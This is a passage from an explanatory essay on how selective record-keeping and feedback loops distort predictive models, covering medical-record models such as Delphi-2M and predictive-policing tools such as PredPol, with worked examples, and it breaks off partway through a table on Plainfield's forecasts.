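In the clinic example, the missing people aren't in the files at all. Often, though, the person or place is on file and only the event is missing, so a model treats the event as if it never happened. The model's estimates are then usually too low, rather than too high as in the clinic example. In district A, for instance, 10% of residents were victims, but only 4% are recorded as victims.

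Counts of events have the same problem. Suppose offences in a district follow a Poisson process, as Liu and colleagues assumed for reports of fallen trees, with an average of λ offences a year. The police record each offence independently with probability *r*. To get the chance of exactly *k* entries in a year, add up the ways it can happen over every possible true number of offences *n*, from *k* upwards:

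P(k entries) = Σ [e^(−λ) λ^n / n!] × [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × r^k (1 − r)^(n − k)

The n! terms cancel. Taking everything that depends only on *k* outside the sum leaves the series for e^(λ(1 − r)), and the whole expression becomes

P(k entries) = e^(−λr) (λr)^k / k!

The number of recorded entries also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λr. The event rate and the recording probability appear only as a product, so we can't estimate them separately, even from the year-to-year variation in entries. A district averages 40 entries a year, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, whether it averages 100 offences and records 40% of them or averages 50 and records 80%.

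This depends on the Poisson assumption. If exactly 100 offences happened every year, as in the two-district example, the scatter would be 4.9, and an agent that knew the number was fixed could work out the recording probability from it. In practice, nobody knows the true number of offences to be fixed.

A larger model doesn't help separate the event rate from the recording probability. If both depend on features such as income or the age of the housing, a neural network can learn how their product depends on those features as precisely as the data allow. But doubling the event rate for some kind of neighbourhood and halving its recording probability leaves every prediction unchanged. Liu and colleagues could separate the two in New York only because duplicate reports gave them a second observation of the same tree.

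*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of models that generate a patient's next diagnoses, tests and visits. In training runs with models of two million to one billion parameters, more computation predictably lowered the loss, which measures error in predicting the next entry in a record. The loss doesn't measure how many events went unrecorded.

Image captions are a looser parallel. People rarely write that a cat is to the left of a dog unless the position matters. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web collection used to train image models, actually describe where objects are in relation to each other. In the open models they tested, which are no longer the newest, adding data or parameters did not produce spatial reasoning or counting. Asking annotators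 for the missing information worked better. More detailed instructions produced two to three times as many captions with counts and positions for the same pictures. Captions do occasionally mention positions, whereas an archive of recorded offences contains no unrecorded ones.

### Delphi-2M and the source of a diagnosis

Delphi-2M, the British model of disease histories, is the clearest measured case of a model learning the recording process. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to read diagnosis codes instead of words, each with the participant's age when the code first appeared.

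The network predicts a rate for each possible next diagnosis. The probability that a given diagnosis comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, and that sum also determines the likely wait. Training compares these predictions with the codes and dates on file. The model's rate for a disease is therefore the rate at which new entries for it appear, which is again the event rate multiplied by the recording probability. In participants the model had not seen in training, the predicted rates closely matched the number of recorded cases.

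UK Biobank assembled its diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practitioners, hospitals, and cancer and death registers, but some of these sources were unavailable for some participants or periods. If a participant's hospital records are missing, so are the diagnoses that only a hospital would have made. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and for diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates on average ten times higher for people who already have other hospital records than for people who don't. Septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, comes from hospital records in 93% of cases, and the model predicts it at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data.

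Missing sources can produce such a gap on their own, as an invented example shows. Of 2,000 participants, 1,000 have hospital records and 1,000 have hospital records that are missing, and 2% of each group develop septicaemia. Half of the first group have an earlier hospital entry, which we assume does not affect their risk. Ten of those 500 people (2%) will have septicaemia on file, as will ten of the other 1,500 (0.67%), because 1,000 of the 1,500 have missing records. A model trained on these records will predict septicaemia at three times the rate for people with an earlier hospital entry, though everyone has the same risk.

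An earlier hospital stay is also a sign of poor health, so some of the tenfold difference is probably real. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of these associations may reflect true diagnostic pathways, or diseases that doctors tend to diagnose in the same setting, but they conclude that others are artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data.

Recruitment also distorted the data. Most participants joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment and mortality appears to jump from zero at enrolment. Records of cancers and other diseases with high mortality are also distorted, because only survivors could join. UK Biobank recorded smoking, drinking and body mass index at enrolment, so a model could wrongly attribute the jump in deaths to these factors. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues randomly moved the dates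 of those entries by up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They think this probably also made the model underestimate the true effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

The researchers then applied Delphi-2M, without retraining, to the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a person who later receives a diagnosis than to one who doesn't. The average AUC was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The Danish diagnoses came mainly from a national hospital register, so the model couldn't use a hospital entry to infer which sources of records a person had. If it had depended mostly on that clue, its accuracy should have fallen further. Much of what it learned therefore seems to hold in both countries. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks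 people, so the predicted rates could still be wrong. The Danish register also lacks illnesses that no doctor diagnosed.

Models can also pass these patterns on to other models. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second version of Delphi-2M entirely on artificial histories generated by the first, and it was nearly as accurate on real participants. Artificial histories may protect patients' privacy, but they presumably reproduce the gaps between data sources as well as the patterns of disease.

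### The timing of laboratory tests

A doctor orders a test for a reason, so the order itself is evidence about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied this evidence in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they checked whether having the test on file, regardless of its result, predicted survival three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, it did for 233 of them (86%). For 211 of those tests, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. Patients were more likely to survive if they had one of the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

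The researchers then compared two predictors: the test result and the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind). For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these tests, or 68%.

Among patients who had a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, survival was higher even when the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of a test can indicate how sick a patient is even though it has no effect on their health. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the pattern.

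Agniel and colleagues predicted survival from one kind of test at a time, using data from 2001 to 2006. A current model that uses the whole chart may depend less on the time of day when a test was done. If it does use that time, a change of routine could make its predictions less accurate. For example, if a hospital began testing every inpatient at 4 am for its laboratory's convenience, the model would overestimate the danger to many patients whose health hadn't changed.

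A test result and the decision to order the test both reveal something about the patient. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single set of records can't separate these two sources of information when doctors' decisions depend on the quantity the test would measure. Nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been, and many different sets of results fit the data. Analysts often fill these gaps with a code such as −1, but then the column of results also records whether doctors chose to test each patient.

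Shahin and colleagues show that comparing hospitals also fails, even though biology should be the same everywhere while habits differ. In their example, worked out here for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, a computer correctly flags 90% of patients with sepsis as high-risk and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of the others do.

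| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 | 510 |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 67.6% | 77.3% |

Flagged patients die more often at Hospital B because more of them really have sepsis. But the records contain only the flags and the deaths, so they would look identical if the flag were always right and Hospital B gave worse care. About 340 flagged patients per hospital are enough to detect the difference in death rates reliably, but no number of patients would show which explanation is correct. Shahin and colleagues find that a test done on every patient can settle the question under certain conditions, for instance if the test captures everything about the patient's health that affects the outcome and every hospital measures it in the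 same way.

### When these patterns are useful

Agniel and colleagues argue that the effects of health-care processes contain information about patients and can improve predictions, so treating them as noise is a mistake. Shahin and colleagues agree that whether someone ordered a test is often among the best predictors. They cite CONCERN, a warning system that uses the pattern of nurses' record-keeping to predict when a patient will get worse. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, and a computer can detect this before any measurement is abnormal. Researchers have evaluated CONCERN in a randomised trial at several sites.

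Hospitals planning beds, like police departments planning paperwork, only need to forecast what will be recorded. Comet's largest version predicted 30-day readmission with an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model built specifically for the task. A model that didn't reflect doctors' habits would probably predict readmission less accurately.

Early diagnosis is harder to judge. For most of the liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diseases that the developers tested, Comet flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before their diagnosis. The developers note that the analysis can't show whether Comet detected disease before doctors suspected it or was responding to signs that doctors were already investigating. A forecast based on those signs would be just as accurate, but it would tell the doctors little they didn't already know.

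### What designers of health-record models do about it

Designers of recent models generally acknowledge the problem. The review *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a patient's recorded future mixes the course of a disease with coding practice, access to care and how closely staff monitor the patient. It asks designers to separate changes in the patient from effects of the recording process as far as possible. The field is still small. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 publications and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, and most existing research uses old records.

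Some predictive models are language models adapted to health records. *EHRWorld* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen models of three sizes on patient records to simulate how a patient's case will develop. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses notes from a single hospital, and software writes the prediction questions and works out the answers. According to the paper's limitations section, documentation habits shape the notes. An event that nobody wrote down could therefore count as one that didn't happen.

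The available remedies are partial, and one introduces a new selection effect. Comet's database covers 310 health systems but misses care that patients receive elsewhere. Its developers therefore train and test the model on patients with enough recorded care, which leaves out people who rarely see a doctor. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes finding biased or poor-quality records before training, but this can't supply diagnoses that nobody made. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors test sicker patients more often, and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

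The most direct check comes from *A Health Trajectory Model with Language-Informed Data Assimilation* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which presents HealthArc, a model that keeps a numerical summary of a hospital patient's condition and revises it with each new observation. To test whether these summaries track the patient's health or only how much staff write down, the researchers sorted patients into two groups by how their summaries changed over time. Adjusted for age and sex, the in-hospital death rate in the worse group was 9.56 times that in the other. When the researchers also adjusted for how much staff had recorded and when, the ratio fell to 4.11 (95% confidence interval 2.32 to 7.30). The second figure covers only patients with complete information on recording, so the adjustment may not explain the whole drop, but a good part of the original difference may have reflected record-keeping.

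In another test, Zhou and colleagues matched each patient with the five whose summaries were most similar, and separately with the five whose charts were most similar in volume and timing. The patients matched by summary were 13.8% closer on a standard score of function in six organ systems than those matched by charting. This is good evidence that HealthArc captures something about the body beyond charting habits, though the margin is modest. The test included only patients with a complete score, which staff recorded far more often for the sicker group. That group made up about 30% of the patients the researchers had sorted, but about 85% (702 of 828) of those with complete scores. HealthArc's training has a similar limit, because its forecasts of blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements are compared only with the measurements that staff later took.

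## How acting on predictions changes the next records

When an institution acts on a model's predictions, its actions help determine what its next records contain. In policing, for example, a model predicts where crime will be highest, and the police send extra patrols there. The officers find and record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported. The developer then retrains the model on the new records, and the forecast for that area goes up.

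Districts A and B each have 100 offences a year, of which the police record 40 in A and 20 in B. Suppose the police conclude that A has twice as much crime and patrol it more heavily, which raises the share of its offences that they record from 40% to 50%. Next year's files will show 50 offences in A and 20 in B. The ratio of recorded offences has grown from 2:1 to 2.5:1, although crime hasn't changed in either district. The mistake happens when the model is retrained and treats a count that depends partly on patrols as if it depended only on crime.

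### Loops in other fields

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "machine-learning model feedback loop" for situations where past decisions control which cases join the training data. For example, lenders learn about repayment only from people who received a loan. In what the paper calls an outcome loop, the decision changes the result itself. A lender that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a sampling loop, the system affects who keeps using it. Voice assistants work less well for non-native speakers, some of whom stop using them, so the next version learns from even fewer non-native voices. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a group can eventually vanish from the training data.

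Acting on a forecast can also reduce the data available for the next one. Suppose demand for a shop's bread is 10, 20 or 30 loaves a day, equally often. The owner stocks 20, the average, and ignores days when customers wanted more than that, because the till doesn't record how many more they wanted. Demand on the remaining days averages 15, so the owner stocks 15. Demand now exceeds the stock on all but the 10-loaf days, so the owner cuts the stock to 10. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) calls this a "censoring trap" and reports simulations in which mixing in older, complete data doesn't prevent it.

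AI agents can have a similar problem. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a design in which one component scores possible interactions and selects which ones the agent carries out. If that component wrongly gives a useful interaction a low score, the agent may never try it, and so never observe an outcome that would correct the score.

A feedback loop can correct a model's mistake when acting on the prediction brings in good information about the people or places the model has misjudged. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a video platform at first underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced accurate new information about what users clicked on, and the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. Police patrols often make mistakes worse, because they bring in information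 mostly about places the police already watch.

### Drug records in Oakland

PredPol, an American company, sold one of the best-known crime prediction programs and published its method. The program adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a simplified version, the predicted crime rate in an area is

rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

where μ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over earlier recorded crimes in the area, and *t* is the number of days since each one. Each crime makes the model expect θ further crimes, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1, a new entry immediately adds 0.05 crimes a day to the forecast and about half that a week later. An offence that nobody records adds nothing. This is where the comparison with earthquakes breaks down, as a remark cited in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains: seismographs are everywhere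 and will detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the city's demographics. The estimated number of drug users in each map square was fairly even across the city, varying mainly with population density. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-White, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

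The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square for extra policing. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. The algorithm had learned this pattern from the existing police files, since the simulation did not yet feed the results of extra policing back into the data.

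To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to its data. They tracked the ratio of predicted crime in the targeted squares to predicted crime elsewhere. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the algorithm predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the squares it had already targeted. Because the 20% was assumed, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in Oakland.

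In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it excludes drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study didn't use predictions that any police force had received. Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland files included drug incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, much like the crime reports that PredPol uses. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home, where the survey-based estimates placed them. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home.

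The reply about homes is only partly convincing, since police make many possession arrests in the street. But the objection affects only the comparison with drug use. The second experiment doesn't depend on the survey. If patrols add entries and the algorithm learns from them, the targeted squares will look worse even if the original files were perfect.

### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the Pólya urn, a classic probability model, to work out where such a loop ends. In the model, one officer patrols two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

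Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime and the urn starts with 40 red balls for A and 20 black balls for B, as in the two districts' files. The officer finds a crime on half of all patrols in either area. Of the first 60 patrols, about 40 go to A and 20 to B, which adds about 20 red balls and 10 black. The urn now holds about 60 red and 30 black. The next 90 patrols add about 30 red and 15 black, bringing the totals to about 90 and 45. Red balls still outnumber black by two to one because A receives twice as many patrols, even though each patrol produces accurate information.

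Chance will move the share of patrols going to A somewhat, but in the long run the share settles on a value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 40 and 20, the share averages two thirds and lies between roughly 54% and 78% about 95% of the time. The chance that A ends up with half the patrols or fewer is below one in 200. An officer who chose areas by coin toss would soon learn that the two were equally safe.

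Feedback can skew the records even when the starting files are unbiased. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so a few chance finds in the first weeks can permanently determine where police go. A 2022 experiment by Adriane Chapman and colleagues suggests that PredPol's algorithm can behave similarly. They scattered simulated crimes at random and sent police to the ten areas that the algorithm ranked highest. Clear hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, but none formed when they removed the feedback.

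The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 20% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. B has two thirds of the crime, so under Ensign and colleagues' goal it should receive two thirds of the patrols. The table shows rounded average results for 100 patrols per round, starting from ten balls of each colour.

| Round | Balls at start (A, B) | Patrols (A, B) | Crimes found (A, B) |
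|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 | 10, 20 |
| 2 | 20, 30 | 40, 60 | 8, 24 |
| 3 | 28, 54 | 34, 66 | 7, 26 |
| 4 | 35, 80 | 30, 70 | 6, 28 |
| 5 | 41, 108 | 28, 72 | 6, 29 |

B's share of patrols is about right in round 3 and then keeps growing. B gains balls both because it has more crime per patrol and because it has more patrols, so the files always overstate its lead. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with more crime eventually receives all the patrols, however small the difference, so B would get them all even if the rates were 10% in A and 11% in B.

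This drift can be very slow. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour and has rates of 10% and 11% needs about 290,000 patrols, or nearly 800 years at one a day, before B receives two thirds of them. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas using Lum and Isaac's data, removing each ball with a probability of 1% a day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The urn started with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in the areas. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

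### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to add only some of the discovered crimes to the urn. After each discovery, they draw a second ball, and they add a ball for the crime only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. This discards a larger share of the discovered crimes in areas that police visit more often.

If 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in either area, officers find 90 crimes in A and ten in B. The rule keeps 10% of the crimes from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine of each and matches the equal crime rates. In round 2 of the table, 40% of patrols went to A and 60% to B. Keeping 60% of A's eight crimes and 40% of B's 24 leaves 4.8 and 9.6, the correct ratio of one to two. This works for any split of patrols as long as both areas receive some, so the urn converges to the true ratio of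 crime rates.

Discarding entries wastes data. In the example with 1,000 patrols, only 18 of 100 entries remain. Ensign and colleagues point out that an analyst could instead keep every entry and give it less weight the more often police visit the area. Survey statisticians do the same when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

The researchers also applied their rule to PredPol's algorithm by filtering its training data, without changing the program. They ran each one-year simulation 300 times, retraining the algorithm every day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle on the correct shares. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

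The rule corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If officers stop twice as many people per patrol in A as in B, they will find more of A's crime on each visit, and the corrected urn will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries on patrol match the true crime rate, and they acknowledge that the solution may fail without that assumption. The rule also can't restore information about an area that nobody visits, so some designs include a few random checks.

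### What citizen reports change

Members of the public can report a crime even where no officer is patrolling. In the urn, these reports add balls of both colours every day, wherever the officer goes. The area with fewer patrols therefore keeps gaining balls, so its colour can't disappear from the urn.

Take the areas with crime rates of 20% and 40% again, and give reported and discovered crimes equal weight. If *x* is the share of patrols going to A, the average number of balls added each day is

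A: 0.1 + 0.1x  B: 0.2 + 0.2(1 − x)

The first term in each expression comes from reports and the second from patrols. The urn settles when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones, at *x* = 0.27. B then receives 73% of the patrols, which is more than the correct 67% but far below the 100% it would receive without reports. The loop persists because the patrol terms still favour the area with more patrols.

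In the Oakland example, the same calculation gives the first area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. This error is small, but the calculation generously assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere. It also uses the urn model, which is simpler than PredPol's algorithm. In simulations, that algorithm seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

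If the two areas have equal crime rates and people report equally in both, even a small weight on reports eventually wipes out an early lead, which keeps patrols from concentrating in one area. But if crime is equal and residents of A report twice as much of it, the urn model eventually sends two thirds of patrols to A, because the difference in reporting determines the split.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general result of this kind. It assumes that each outcome is the sum of a part that the model can't influence, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's current prediction. Retraining then follows the rule

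next prediction = (stable signal + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

where β is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty that the developer can use to shrink predictions. Suppose residents of A report 40 crimes a year and residents of B report 20, and patrols find half as many crimes as the model predicts, so β is 0.5. With no penalty and a first prediction of zero, the forecasts for A run 40, 60, 70, 75 and approach 80. Those for B approach 40. With β at 1.5, the forecasts would grow without limit, but a penalty of δ = 1 makes them settle at 80 and 40 again.

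Hardt's result counters the idea that feedback always runs away. An urn model fed only by patrol records has no stable signal, but real police files also contain calls from the public, which provide one. However, the theorem doesn't require the stable signal to be the true crime rate. In this example it is the number of reports, so retraining settles on a ratio of two to one even if A and B have the same amount of crime. Stronger feedback in one place can also change the ratio. With β at 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B, and no penalty, the forecasts settle at 160 and 40, or four to one.

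### Training on victim reports

Companies that sell crime prediction software have argued that the research on feedback loops misrepresents their products. PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of a rival program, HunchLab, said their crime data came from victims' reports. This is a reasonable defence against the most extreme loop, because victims' reports depend much less than arrests on where officers go, though they still depend partly on policing. If Levitt's estimate of 1.2% more reports for 10% more officers held for neighbourhoods, and police patrolled in proportion to reports, a two-to-one gap in reports between two neighbourhoods would grow to only about 2.2 to one.

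The larger problem is the gap in crime reporting that existed before any patrols. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this gap with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

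The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and share of victims, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Both models were similar to PredPol's and had the same structure as the process that generated the crimes, so little of the error could come from a poor choice of model. On each of 189 days, each model chose the 50 one-square-kilometre areas with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city's area. The researchers repeated this 50 times with new artificial crimes.

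The model given complete data selected about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the model given reported crimes did not. In Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate and the highest share of victims, the model using reported crimes selected only 20.4% as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it selected 126.1% as many. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where the reporting rate was 15%, a square needed on average 2.7 times as much actual crime to qualify as a hot spot as a square in Kennedy. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, produced similar errors.

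Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the truth, but often selected the wrong squares. Suppose two squares each have ten crimes, and victims report 20% of crimes in their district. By chance, the police might hear of three crimes in one square and one in the other. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15 and five, so the estimates are right on average but wrong for both squares. Correcting them would require reporting rates for each square, which a survey of 10,000 people can't provide. The survey also records where victims live rather than where the crimes happened.

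The errors in Bogotá didn't consistently disadvantage poor districts. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, and both rich and poor districts would have received too few patrols. The pattern could be different in a city where poorer residents report less crime. The simulation also had no feedback loop, because police never acted on its predictions. It shows that victim reports can misdirect patrols before any feedback occurs.

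### PredPol and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Police forces sent officers to crime hot spots long before they had predictive software, so the relevant comparison is often between two methods that both learn from police records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for Baltimore. It simulated PredPol's algorithm and two hot-spot maps, which show the smoothed density of past crimes across the city. One map used the previous month's crimes and the other used at least a year's.

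The simulation began on January 1, 2019 and lasted 300 days. It treated the crimes in the city's files as all the crimes that happened. Each day a method assigned officers to places, the officers detected some of the crimes in their neighbourhoods, and those crimes were added to the data for the next day. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime, two had 75% and three had 87.5%. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. In the settings with reports, the public reported 40% of crimes everywhere.

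On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. But its bias tended to grow faster, and by the last day the long-term map was detecting the most crime in six settings. The table shows how many settings had each kind of inequality increase over time.

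| Method | Inequality between neighbourhoods | Racial gap in police relative to crime | Racial gap in police share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| One-month map | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Long-term map | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Patrols could become more concentrated in particular neighbourhoods while the racial gap shrank. Semsar and colleagues found that whenever a racial gap narrowed, patrols had initially favoured neighbourhoods of one race and were shifting towards those of the other. They didn't run a longer simulation, but they think the shift might have continued in one, closing the gap and then opening it in the opposite direction. Real crime also moved around the city during the 300 days, and new reports could draw officers away from places where they were concentrated. Bias could therefore subside and grow again, unlike in the urn model, where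 crime rates never change.

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol increasingly targeted Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the places it over-policed most often were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. We therefore can't infer from Lum and Isaac's result for drug crime in Oakland which residents a similar program would over-police in another city, or in Oakland with different records.

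The study found that more even policing went with higher accuracy, but this should be treated with some caution because the detection formula favours spreading officers out. Under the formula, two officers detect an average of 7.5 crimes if both are in one neighbourhood with ten crimes, and ten if they are in separate neighbourhoods with ten crimes each. Real detection may not follow this pattern. The comparison between methods is more informative, since all three used the same formula, but eight settings in one city are too few to establish that PredPol is generally fairer than a hot-spot map.

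### Deterrence and trust

In most of these simulations, police discover crime but don't prevent it. Patrols are meant to prevent it, and if they do, the loop can reverse. Suppose a district has 100 offences, of which police record 40. Extra patrols prevent 20 offences and raise the share recorded from 40% to 60%. Police then record 48 of the remaining 80, so the district looks more dangerous although it has become safer. If the share rises only to 45%, they record 36, and the model will recommend fewer patrols. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a program could move police away from neighbourhoods because the police there were deterring crime.

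Patrols may also move crime elsewhere or change how willing people are to call the police. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) models crime policy in Bolivia and includes both effects. In the model, hot-spot policing pushes some crime into places without extra patrols, and a victim's chance of reporting a crime depends partly on trust in institutions. The simulation counts actual and reported crimes separately, so a reform that increases trust in the police can increase reports without appearing to increase crime.

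A more detailed simulation would still need values for deterrence, displacement and trust that police files alone don't supply. The Baltimore study assumed the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, although the Bogotá survey found that the highest district rate was about two and a half times the lowest. Simulations can show that a loop follows from certain assumptions, and the urn model proves it for a simple case. Measuring the loop's strength in a real city requires evidence from police forces that have used such predictions.

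## What happened when police forces used crime predictions

Field evidence covers two kinds of crime prediction software, which the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* calls place-based and person-based. Place-based software forecasts where crime will occur, and person-based software forecasts who will commit it or be a victim of it. Either kind can fail because police records are selective, because the forecasts are poor even for recorded crime, or because officers ignore or misuse the forecasts. Better data would help only with the first two problems.

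### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

PredPol, the program that Lum and Isaac tested on Oakland's drug records, was among the most widely used crime prediction programs. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (The Markup, 2021) estimates that more than one in 33 US residents could have been subject to patrols directed by its forecasts between 2018 and 2021. The Markup and Gizmodo, two news organisations, found the forecasts on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them from 38 police and sheriff's departments. Each forecast specified a type of crime, a police shift and an area about 500 by 500 feet.

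The Markup matched the boxes to census areas of 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a larger share of low-income households. Ten jurisdictions didn't follow the trend, in some cases because many boxes fell on shopping-centre car parks in affluent White neighbourhoods.

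The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that some areas received more boxes because people there reported more crime. That may well be true, but reports don't measure how much more crime those areas had. According to a federal report cited in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), White victims were less likely than Black or Hispanic victims to report crimes to the police. If that held in these 38 places, a program trained on victims' reports would send too few patrols to White neighbourhoods. The journalists had no independent measure of crime for each area, so they could show who lived in the areas that received boxes, but not how much of the pattern came from selective records.

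Some departments made the selection effects worse by predicting crimes that depend on officers' discretion. PredPol advised its customers against this, but Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences. Other problems came from how departments set up the software. In one part of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, PredPol predicted an assault or vehicle burglary 12,187 times in under two years, or about 19 times a day. The company said the police had produced extra predictions by creating too many shifts.

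Nobody knows how often officers followed the forecasts, because nearly every department refused to release the data. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, The Markup found that arrest rates in the predicted places were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. In Los Angeles, an official inspector found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. Elgin, Illinois, stopped using the software, which its deputy police chief called "policing bias-by-proxy" in Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*.

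### Plainfield, New Jersey

A patrol might prevent a predicted crime, so measuring the accuracy of forecasts requires places where officers did not respond to them. Plainfield was close to ideal because its police had bought the software but told The Markup that they rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Officers were in the predicted area during the predicted shift for only 129 of 23,760 predictions, and the department said even those visits were coincidences.

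The Markup compared the other 23,631 predictions with crimes reported between February and December 2018. It counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type was reported in the box during the shift.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
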